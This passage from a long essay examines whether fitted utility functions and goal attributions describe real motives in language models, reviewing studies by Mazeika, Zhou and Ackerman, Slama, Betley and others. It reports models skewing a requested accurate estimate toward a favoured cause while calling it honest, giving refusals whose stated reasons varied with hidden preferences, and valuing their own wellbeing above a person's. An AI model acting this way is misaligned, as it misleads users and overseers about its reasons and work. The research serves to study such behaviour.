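The number β stands for how reliably the mouse picks the better action. At 0 it moves at random, and as β rises it approaches perfect choice. This formula adds as little as possible to the assumption that the mouse achieves a certain level of success, and otherwise treats its behaviour as random. The best prediction comes from setting β to the natural logarithm of 2, which gives a probability of 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8 for moving towards the cheese. MEG is the average logarithm of the probability this prediction gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for a random guess:

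MEG = (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. In a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues found that an agent's score for the task's reward function fell as its behaviour became more random. The score also fell when they enlarged the target area, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

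A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the same utility function predicts its moves just as well if β is negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The score also depends on which variables the researcher chooses, which is a more serious limitation. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation can get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative.

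Rajcic and Søgaard take this kind of objection further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering aimlessly get the same goal-directedness score. If there is cheese, the mouse might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a single run towards the cheese fits all three. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that a measure of it shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

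An interpretivist can reply that fit is what matters, and that further tests would narrow down the goal. If we replaced the cheese with bread, for example, a hungry mouse would still run towards it. But the researcher has to choose which goals to test. If every goal on the list is something a person might want, the best-fitting goal will be too.

### Charity

The philosophers David Lewis and Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about someone, including how she would behave in any circumstances, but nothing about what she believes, wants or means. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* calls the person being interpreted Karla. Lewis and Davidson argued that the interpreter could work out Karla's beliefs and desires with the help of some general principles. Working them out in this way is known as radical interpretation.

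One principle is to treat Karla as rational, by giving her probabilities and utilities under which her choices maximise expected utility. But very different combinations can fit the same choices, as with the street seller choosing between umbrellas and ice cream. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, explains that Lewis therefore added a principle of charity, which favours attitudes that "we would deem reasonable" for someone who has lived Karla's life.

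Suppose a company uses an AI system to decide refund claims. The system pays claims that come with a clean receipt and refuses those with an altered one. Refusing a claim has a value of 0, and two readings of the system fit its behaviour:

| | Charitable reading | Uncharitable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Value of paying an honest claim | 10 | −5 |
| Value of paying a false claim | −5 | 10 |
| Probability of honesty, clean receipt | 0.9 | 0.1 |
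| Probability of honesty, altered receipt | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected value of paying, clean receipt | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Expected value of paying, altered receipt | −2 | −2 |

On the charitable reading, the system wants honest customers to get their money back. On the uncharitable reading, it wants to reward cheats and treats a clean receipt as a sign of cheating. New evidence may not distinguish between these readings, because whatever suggests honesty on one can suggest fraud on the other.

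Lewis's principle rules out the uncharitable reading, since it would be absurd to treat clean receipts as evidence of fraud. A third possibility is that the system doesn't care about honesty at all. Its developers may have trained it on the decisions of clerks who looked only at the paperwork, so that it values paying claims with clean receipts. An interpreter who asks what a sensible person in the job would want will say that the system wants to be fair to honest customers, while one who knows about the training may say that it wants to pay claims with clean receipts.

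We could test this by having a customer submit a clean receipt and admit it is forged. A system that cared about honesty would refuse the claim, while one that cared only about receipts would pay it. Without such a test, we have to rely on our own idea of a sensible goal, and the system's goal may then look human only because we assumed it would be.

Dennett's method carries a similar risk. He suggested starting with the desires a system ought to have, which for people include survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain. That list is a good starting point for an evolved animal. If we used the same list for an AI system, we would credit it with a desire to survive before we had seen it do anything to avoid being shut down.

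Lewis's version of charity is instead based on what would be reasonable given the life someone has lived, and the nearest thing an AI system has to a life is its training. But *Radical interpretation and decision theory* points out that three interpreters with different beliefs and desires would probably each give a different charitable reading of the same person.

### A trilemma for radical interpretation

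The same paper argues that decision theory can't give the interpreter what Lewis and Davidson needed. Both relied on a representation theorem for Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility theory. According to the paper, this theorem and its main alternatives each face at least one of three problems.

Jeffrey's theorem makes modest assumptions about Karla's preferences, but those preferences fix only the product of a probability and a utility, leaving each underdetermined. If the product is 3, the probability could be 0.6 and the utility 5, or the probability 0.5 and the utility 6. Two interpretations can therefore fit all her choices and still differ on which of two sentences she thinks is more likely. One might give the sentences probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other 0.4 and 0.6. If she accepts whatever she thinks is more likely than not, the interpreter can't tell which sentence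 she accepts, which Davidson needed to know before he could work out what her sentences meant.

Savage's theorem gives unique probabilities, but it doesn't apply to real people because they don't meet its conditions. It requires Karla to have preferences about acts that would lead to the same outcome whatever happened. If she thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity, she must have preferences about an act that would have the same outcome whether or not one did, and no such act is possible. If interpretivists used this theorem to say what beliefs are, they would have to conclude that people without preferences about impossible acts have no beliefs.

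Other theorems avoid these problems by using more information about Karla, but the interpreter has no way to get it. This is the problem of inaccessibility. James Joyce's approach adds facts about which things she considers more likely than others, but these are among the facts the interpreter was trying to discover. Richard Bradley's approach adds preferences about conditional statements. Karla might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if it is beef. The interpreter can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but her choice won't show which conditional she prefers.

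The trilemma assumes there is a fact about what Karla believes, and the paper sets aside versions of interpretivism that deny this. Dennett could accept that when two interpretations predict her behaviour equally well, neither is uniquely correct. Lewis thought any serious remaining ambiguity would mean we hadn't yet found all the principles of interpretation. Elliott, who thinks Lewis was broadly right, argues that representation theorems could never have helped much, and that Lewis needed further limits on which beliefs and desires an agent could have. The need for these limits makes charity more important, so the interpreter's idea of what is reasonable has more influence over the result.

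### Language models

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe how interpretivism would apply to language models. Whether a model had a goal would depend on the overall pattern of its behaviour, and it wouldn't need any particular kind of internal state. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine whether the models meet this standard.

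A language model on its own can only produce text, which is one reason to doubt that it has beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who could act only through text could still have them. They also cite experiments by Mei and others with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously been the responder, and ChatGPT-4 tended to ask for less as responder if it had previously been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this behaviour suggests the kind of planning that beliefs and desires would explain, but they don't consider it decisive.

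They see instability as potentially the most serious problem, because a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent, one that wants to win at chess, say, and another that wants to write a poem. Another is that the model has the same goal in every conversation, such as pleasing the user. These replies lead to different predictions. If a user playing chess mentions that losing makes him miserable, an agent that wants to win will keep trying to beat him, while one that wants to please him may let him win.

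*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that the intentional stance is often useful for language models, but notes that their beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. A model may also treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An interpreter who overlooks this could mistake a character's goals for the model's own.

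The 2026 version of Goldstein and Levinstein's paper is still tentative about whether language models have beliefs and desires. It contrasts its approach with that of Cappelen and Dever (2025), who argue that the models do have them because they can answer questions and make suggestions.

Chalmers is more cautious in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he describes the systems we talk to as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief as interpretivists define a belief, but offers the definition only as the meaning of a new term. We can then say that Claude seems to have a quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists, without deciding whether it really wants to. This helps us predict what Claude will do, but leaves open whether interpretivism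 is true.

*AI and World Models* (2026) rejects such attributions altogether. It warns that people instinctively take the intentional stance towards anything that can converse, and asserts that language models contain no beliefs or feelings. The warning is reasonable, but an interpretivist wouldn't accept that a system lacks beliefs or goals just because it lacks some internal feature.

### Block's machine

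In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that what happens inside matters. Its programmers write and store every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. It could converse as well as a person, but Block argued that all the intelligence would belong to the programmers. If he is right, behaving intelligently isn't enough to have a mind, and a similar machine could behave as if it had goals without wanting anything.

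Nobody could build the machine. If the person typing could choose from 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 20 turns, there would be 10^60 possible sequences, far more than there are atoms on Earth. Block replied that his argument concerns what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be possible in principle.

An interpretivist could insist that the machine does have beliefs and desires, since attributing them gives a much shorter way to predict its replies than the table does. This is consistent, but hard to believe of a machine that only looks things up. The interpretivist could instead require the right sort of internal process in addition to fitting the pattern. That seems more plausible, but it gives up the claim that having a goal consists only in fitting the pattern.

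Researchers can investigate whether a real AI system's behaviour comes from something like a lookup table. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. At first it got every training question right but did badly on new ones, which suggests it had memorised the answers. With more training, it learned a general method and did well on new questions too.

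Othello-GPT is a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers used its internal activity to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, and were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. In another test, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The model did just as well on those games as on the others, which is good evidence that it isn't just looking up stored games. But the researchers were testing whether it made legal moves, so the results don't show that it wants to win.

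## Do utilities fitted to language models move them to act?

Unlike Othello-GPT, an assistant model can answer questions about what it prefers, and researchers have fitted utility functions to such answers. A fitted utility function might only summarise how the model answers these questions. It would describe a motive if the same preferences also influenced what the model does in other situations, so the most useful experiments observe models during tasks other than stating preferences.

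### From paired choices to a utility function

The later experiments mostly build on a method that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues applied to 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". In each prompt, they gave a model two of these, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

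Mazeika and colleagues asked the model about each pair of outcomes in both orders. A model that always answered "A" would therefore choose each one half the time and count as indifferent. The prompt doesn't let a model answer that it has no preference, so a preferential gap, like that of the woman choosing between careers, could also look like indifference.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as varying from one occasion to the next around an average. The probability of choosing x over y is:

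P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² is the variance, which measures how much the utility fluctuates. The function Φ converts the result into a probability, which is 0.5 when the two averages are equal.

Suppose a language model chooses a bicycle over a parrot 73 percent of the time, and a parrot over an umbrella 66 percent of the time. If every variance is 0.5, average utilities of 1 for the bicycle, 0.4 for the parrot and 0 for the umbrella fit these choices. The same numbers predict that it will choose the bicycle over the umbrella 84 percent of the time. Researchers can leave some comparisons out of the fit and check whether the utilities predict them. If so, the choices are consistent enough for a single ranking to describe them.

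### Consistency and what it shows

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger and more capable models chose more consistently. If a model answered at random, its preferences among any three outcomes would form a cycle a quarter of the time, as the money-pump agent's did among tea, coffee and cocoa. The largest models' preferences formed cycles less than 1 percent of the time. In larger models, fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results.

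They also used a model's internal activity to predict the utility they had fitted to its choices for each outcome. In larger models, this worked almost as well as fitting the choices directly. This suggests that the model contains information about how it ranks the outcomes, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information to decide what to do. Showing that would require changing the internal activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

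One of their tests let models answer freely. For example, they asked which painting a model would save from a fire at a museum in Boston if it could save only one. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is a better test than asking a model to choose between A and B, but the model is still only saying what it would do in a hypothetical situation.

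Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Some of the values they report are disturbing. To compare human lives, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States, then saving one Japanese person has the same utility as saving ten Americans, because ln(10) is about 2.3. The paper reports roughly this exchange rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also reports that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and notes that the model might deny favouring one country over another if asked directly.

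The consistency of the answers is good evidence that they aren't random, but weaker evidence of motivation. A dog show judge may rank a hundred dogs consistently without wanting any of them. Her ranking is an assessment, and to find out whether she wants one of the dogs, we would have to see what she is willing to do to get it.

### A prize for good writing

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports a test of this kind on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities to each model's choices among outcomes in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. Most of these outcomes involved saving lives, such as those of 60 giant pandas. The utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting with an average accuracy of 94.4 percent.

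They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese into English. The prompt presented each task as a competition and said a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair of texts without knowing which outcome went with which text.

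If the preferred outcomes had motivated the models, the texts they wrote for those outcomes should have won clearly more than half of the comparisons. They won 51.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). The preferred outcome had no reliable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The interval is consistent with a very small effect, but not with one nearly as large as the effect of simply asking for good work.

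Zhou and Ackerman also measured the effect of stressing how important it was to do well. They gave both prompts the same outcome, funding for treatment at a children's hospital, and added a passage about the importance of doing well to only one. The texts written with this passage won 76.8 percent of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. So the models could write better than they normally did, and the judges could tell. The passage also made the incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two words, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

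The evidence also counted against several other explanations of the null result. Larger differences in utility did not produce higher win rates, as they should have if the outcomes had simply differed too little in value. The models wrote no better when they had the prospect of saving 1,000 people than when nothing was at stake. Zhou and Ackerman also found no effect when they let the models reason before writing their essays.

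However, some consequences did affect the writing. When winning would fund a harmful cause and the model didn't refuse outright, its text won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with texts written for a contest with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. The models may have disliked the outcome and held back, or training against harmful requests may also produce half-hearted compliance, which could happen without any thought of the outcome. Under either explanation, the consequence named in the prompt changed how the models wrote.

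Zhou and Ackerman conclude that fitted utilities do not identify desires that motivate models in the way similar preferences might motivate an animal. They add that they did not test the most advanced models, and that preferences might affect behaviour in settings they didn't try.

### Advice, refusals and reading questions

Preferences had more influence in a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied how five unnamed advanced models ranked 72 entities to which a user might donate money. They inferred each model's ranking from choices between pairs, and for half of the entities they also asked for the ranking directly. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement).

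In separate conversations, Slama and colleagues asked which of two entities a user should donate to. All five models gave advice that closely matched their own preferences, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. When the researchers asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. But asking where a user should donate is very similar to asking which entity is better. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to rely on their own preferences.

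The models often refused to give this advice, so Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get a valid answer. All five refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked low. The reasons they gave also changed. Three of the models nearly always said that donating was a personal decision when they refused a question about a favoured entity, but they gave that reason in only 51 to 61 percent of refusals about the least favoured entities. A user who received one such refusal could not tell that the model's ranking had made it more likely.

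The test of performance used yes-or-no questions about short passages of text. The prompt said that the user was in a competition and would donate the winnings from correct answers to a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity stood to benefit, one showed some sign of the opposite, and two showed no clear relationship. Even in the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 percent for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

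Slama and colleagues also gave the models longer tasks that required tools such as web search, including some computer security puzzles. They found that preferences had no effect on performance, but they could compare only ten entities per model and might have missed a small effect. They suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh any influence of preferences on performance. They also think their results probably reflect associations learned from training data rather than models deliberately pursuing what they prefer.

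### Estimates that land on the right side

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences often affect their answers even when the user wants accuracy, so helpfulness does not always override those preferences. In one experiment, models estimated quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend in which the size of the estimate would decide whether a donation went to a good cause or a bad one. The threshold was the model's median estimate when the user mentioned no bet, so a model that ignored the bet should land on each side about half the time.

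Betley and colleagues measured the bias as follows, where p is the share of estimates that led to the good donation:

bias = 2 × (p − 0.5)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, meaning roughly 90 percent of their estimates led to the good donation. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16, with 58 percent of its estimates leading to the good donation. The user had asked for the most accurate estimate, so the biased models acted against the request.

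In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, and a higher one would help the other. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots, then revised its assumptions about the number of spots per giraffe until it reached 36 million, repeatedly describing its estimate as honest. Some of Alibaba's Qwen models instead wrote openly that they were aiming for the good cause. A model's written reasoning is therefore an unreliable guide to whether an outcome influenced it.

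In the bet, Betley and colleagues inferred the models' moral values from the bias itself, without using fitted utilities. In another experiment, they measured preferences separately by asking models to rate 100 leisure activities. Then, in new conversations, they asked the models to choose at random between two of the activities for a group of friends in Los Angeles. GPT-5.5's rating of an activity had a correlation of 0.82 with how often it chose that activity. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could look up the exact time and use the digits as a source of randomness, and to 0.14 when it could flip a fair coin.

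The clock worked less well than the coin because models often looked up the time first and decided afterwards how to turn the digits into a choice. Claude Opus 4.7 had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run, it looked up the time and then applied a rule that selected the mountain. In another, the same rule would have selected the nightclub, so it used a different rule and chose the mountain again. We would expect a system with a goal to reach the same result by different means. The mountain was the first of the two options, so a habit of naming the first option could also explain these two runs, but not the correlation between ratings and choices across thousands of randomly drawn pairs.

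The goal might still be to do what is best for the friends. Betley and colleagues tested this by asking the models how good each activity would be for the user. Personal ratings usually explained the choices better, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule out the goal of helping the friends, which fitted better for one version of Claude Opus 4.8.

In an exploratory test of effort, they also told models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before each model stopped. Models made more attempts for recipients they said they liked. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

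This seems to conflict with the writing contest, since persistence is a form of effort. But the correlation could also come from reluctance to help certain recipients. GPT-5.5 refused every request to send money to the Democratic National Committee, and Betley and colleagues left refusals out of the analysis. A model that is somewhat reluctant to help a recipient may agree to try and then stop early, even if it cares little whether anyone else receives the money.

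### Whether the results conflict

The experiments differ in how the outcome depends on what the model does:

| Experiment | What brings about the outcome | Influence of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Donation advice (Slama and colleagues) | The user follows the advice | Strong in all five models |
| Giraffe bet (Betley and colleagues) | The estimate falls on one side of a threshold | From strong to weak, depending on the model |
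| Bitcoin transfer (Betley and colleagues) | The transfer goes through | Moderate in three models |
| Reading questions (Slama and colleagues) | The answer is correct | Very small, and not always in the expected direction |
| Writing contest (Zhou and Ackerman) | The text is judged the best | None detected |

One explanation is that preferences affect behavior more when the model's action decides the outcome. Suppose a model values a donation at 100. If writing a better essay raises the donation's chance of winning a contest from 1 to 2 percent, the extra effort is worth 1. In the bet, moving an estimate across the threshold makes the donation certain, so it could be worth as much as 100. A model with the same motive in both cases would have far more reason to act on it in the bet.

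This can't be the whole explanation. The user also wanted the models to try harder in the contest, whereas shifting the estimate went against the user's request. A model that wanted the outcome and had no reason to save effort should have written better even for a small increase in its chance of winning. The reading questions are also hard to explain this way, because a correct answer led fairly directly to a donation. The models may not have been able to improve much on their best answers, but they could easily have given wrong ones when an entity they disliked stood to gain. None of them did this much.

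Another explanation is that preferences affect a model's judgments more than its effort. When a model advises a user or estimates an uncertain number, it has to choose among answers that all seem acceptable, and a favourable association could influence which one it gives. Looking up a fact in a passage involves no such choice. On this account, the fitted utility describes a bias in judgment, which a model could have without working harder for what it prefers.

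The choice of models doesn't seem to explain the difference. Betley and colleagues tested several models more advanced than those in the writing contest, but both studies included Kimi K2.5. It was biased in the bet, yet it didn't reliably write better for outcomes it preferred. The outcomes also differed, since the bet set a good cause against a bad one, while the contest mostly compared different groups whose lives might be saved. A model may care about good and bad causes without caring much which species or country benefits, even if it ranks them consistently when asked.

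Each of these accounts fits at least some of the results, and no experiment here changed only the link between the action and the outcome. The evidence counts against the claim that a utility function fitted to paired choices will generally predict how hard a model works, but it doesn't support the claim that models have no preferences that influence what they do.

### When the same question gets two answers

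If a model used a single internal scale of value, different ways of asking about the same options should give matching numbers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this with flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked for the most, in dollars, that the user would pay for an item. In other questions, they asked how much the price of one offer would have to change before the user was indifferent between it and another.

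Suppose a model's answers imply that the user would pay up to $400 for one flight and $450 for another, and the flights cost $300 and $380. The first would leave the user $100 better off and the second $70, so the second flight's price would have to fall by $30 to make them equally attractive. If the model's answer is instead that the price would have to rise by $20, no single set of values for the flights fits all its answers. The answers also conflict on which flight the user should buy, because a $20 rise implies that the second is the better deal.

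Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times to separate real disagreement from random variation. For every model, they rejected the hypothesis that a single utility function produced all the average answers. The best-fitting values differed from those answers by an average of 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9 to 44.9 percent for hotels. When they compared the two methods on individual pairs of offers, the results differed by more than chance would explain in 42 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the model. In 2 to 13 percent of cases, the two methods clearly ranked the offers in opposite order.

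This is compatible with the 94.4 percent accuracy that Zhou and Ackerman found, because their models only had to choose between two outcomes, and choices can form a consistent ranking even when the amounts attached to them don't add up. Ford and colleagues also assumed that a dollar is worth the same to the user whichever item she buys. More importantly, the models were judging on behalf of someone else, so the inconsistency is weak evidence about their own motives. But it is a reason to doubt that the size of a fitted utility, as opposed to the order of the options, will carry over from one kind of question to another.

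### Costs inferred from medical decisions

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts from decisions instead of stated preferences. The researchers gave four models medical cases and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. In a separate prompt, they asked for the probability that the patient was ill. They then estimated the penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the decisions.

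For example, suppose a model thinks a patient has a 30 percent chance of being ill. A false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. The expected costs are:

Diagnose the illness: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

Rule it out: 0.3 × 4 = 1.2

Defer: 0.5

A perfectly consistent model would defer, but real models sometimes choose differently, so Yamin and colleagues also had to make an assumption about errors. They used the multinomial logit model, which is standard in economics. It has the same form as the formula that predicted the mouse's moves towards the cheese, with β fixed at 1 and the negative of the expected cost in place of utility. In the example, this gives a 43 percent chance of deferring, 35 percent of diagnosing the illness and 21 percent of ruling it out. The formula treats departures from the best action as random, with those of higher expected cost less likely, so it can't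 represent systematic mistakes. If a model deferred out of habit whenever a case looked complicated, researchers using this method would infer that it assigned a low cost to deferring. Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't separate values from errors applies here too, and the logit formula separates them only by assuming what form the errors take.

The inferred costs, combined with each model's own probabilities, matched 61 to 82 percent of its decisions. When Yamin and colleagues asked the models what costs they were using, the answers matched only 24 to 60 percent. The comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers estimated them from the same decisions. Even so, a description of priorities that fits only a quarter of a model's decisions is poor evidence of that model's goals.

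The inferred costs also changed with the prompt. Several models deferred almost every case at first, so the inferred cost of deferring was close to zero. When the prompt included a probability of illness, they made more diagnoses, and the inferred cost of deferring rose. That probability should change a model's beliefs about the patient but not its priorities. Either the models' priorities shifted, or their earlier deferring never reflected a priority.

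The method was still useful for prediction. When Yamin and colleagues told the models to adopt particular costs, the inferred costs usually moved in the right direction, though some moved too little, too far or the wrong way. They could predict the instruction's benefit from the costs inferred afterwards, with a correlation of 0.91. This suggests that the costs describe how a model decides under one prompt. A motive would have to be more stable, or at least change for reasons we could identify.

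### How the preferences compare with people's

Most of these experiments didn't ask people the same questions, so they offer little direct evidence that models value what people value. A partial exception is a test of patience in which Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. Economists usually expect a perfectly consistent chooser to discount the future exponentially, by the same proportion for every month of delay. People tend to discount hyperbolically, so the value they place on a reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows.

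If a ten-month delay reduces the value of $1,000 to $500, exponential discounting makes it worth $250 after twenty months and about $16 after sixty. A hyperbolic curve that also reaches $500 at ten months gives $333 and $143. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly, and the hyperbolic fit was better in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues' main analysis excluded models whose choices didn't produce a consistent curve.

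The same unusual curve describes discounting in both people and models, so they are formally similar in a rather specific sense. But a person may discount this way because an immediate reward is tempting, whereas GPT-4o was never going to receive the $1,000. It was trained on a great deal of text by people who do receive money, so the similarity could come from human writing and need not involve anything like impatience.

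Mazeika and colleagues compared the models' political values with those of American politicians, but a language model played the politicians, so the comparison is only as accurate as its imitation of them. The models' rankings were close to one another. They also found that the utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable, and they suggest that this is because the models learned from much of the same text.

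### What would show that a fitted utility is a motive

A better test would vary whether the model's action affects the outcome. The bitcoin experiment could have two versions, both asking a model to send money to UNICEF. In one, UNICEF gets the money only if the transfer goes through. In the other, the user says that a colleague will make the same payment tonight if the transfer fails. A model that wants UNICEF to have the money has less reason to keep trying in the second version, whereas a model that is just more willing to do errands for UNICEF than for a political party would be about equally persistent in both.

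The writing contest could vary the same link by stating how much the essay affects the outcome. The prompt might say that the sponsor will fund the outcome whatever the model writes, or that a better essay will raise the chance of funding by 10 or 90 percentage points. If the fitted utility describes a motive, essays should improve as the link gets stronger, especially for the outcomes the model ranks highest. Researchers would have to fit the utilities beforehand, so that they couldn't choose values to suit the results. They would also need to check that the model understood the odds, since a model that overlooked them would produce the same null result as one that had no motive to act.

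The model should also find other ways to reach the outcome. If the transfer tool keeps failing and a second one is available, the model should switch sooner for recipients it ranks highly. The changing rules for reading the clock may be a small example, though in that case the model was choosing an activity for other people and may have been acting in their interests.

Finally, researchers could intervene on the internal activity from which Mazeika and colleagues predicted utilities. For example, they could alter the part that represents how good it would be for UNICEF to receive money, while keeping the prompt the same. If the model then chooses UNICEF more often in paired comparisons and also makes more attempts at the transfer, the same internal state is producing both the ranking and the effort. If only the paired choices change, the researchers have found how the model answers questions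 about its preferences, but not what makes it persist.

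## Does Bayesian updating show that two systems reason alike?

Bayes' rule describes how a system should revise its beliefs, whereas a fitted utility function is supposed to describe what the system wants. If people and language models both roughly follow the rule, one might conclude that they reason alike, even if they want different things.

Bayesian models predict a good deal of human judgement. *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, 2012) cites a 2006 study of everyday predictions, such as how long a man of a given age will live. The researchers measured how lifespans and other quantities vary and used those figures as priors. People's predictions came close to the Bayesian ones, which suggests they had a good sense of how the quantities vary.

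### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Language models can also pick up a pattern from a prompt, without any change to their weights. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 thinks the likeliest way to continue "Marie Curie was" is "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suggested that a hidden concept shapes each document in the training text. In short biographies, for example, a nationality often follows a name. To predict such a document well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it can do the same with a prompt:

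P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Suppose there are only two concepts, with priors of 0.2 and 0.8. In the first, a nationality follows each name, and in the second, an occupation usually does. An example like the one about Einstein has probability 0.6 under the first and 0.1 under the second. After two such examples, the probability of the nationality concept is 0.2 × 0.36 / (0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.9. If "Polish" then has probability 0.7 under the first and 0.1 under the second, the model should give it 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64.

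Xie and colleagues proved that a model of this kind makes the best possible prediction if it has enough examples and the concept behind the prompt is distinct enough from the others. They also trained small networks on artificial documents with hidden concepts. Both transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design, learned from examples in the prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models.

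The proof assumes that the model has matched the statistics of its training text exactly. Any system that did so, whether a transformer or a gigantic lookup table, would give Bayesian answers, because the formula follows from the laws of probability and the way the documents arise. The theory therefore predicts a model's answers without showing how the model arrives at them.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) has a similar limit, despite its title. It splits a model's average squared error into two parts:

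error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The posterior variance is the error that an ideal Bayesian predictor would still make, and it shrinks as the prompt gets longer. The Bayes gap measures how far the model's predictions are from the ideal predictor's. If the ideal predictor has an error of 4 and the model has an error of 5, the gap is 1. A gap of zero would mean the model and the ideal predictor always made the same predictions, but they could still use different methods.

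### Imagining the next toss

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used the martingale property to test whether real language models give Bayesian answers. Under this property, a Bayesian who imagines more data using only her own predictions should, on average, end up with the prediction she started with.

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and someone starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After she sees two heads and a tail, Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the next toss. If she imagines that toss coming up heads, her prediction of heads on the following toss rises to 0.67. If she imagines tails, it falls to 0.5. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the average is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. Her average prediction should stay the same because she learns nothing about the coin by imagining a toss.

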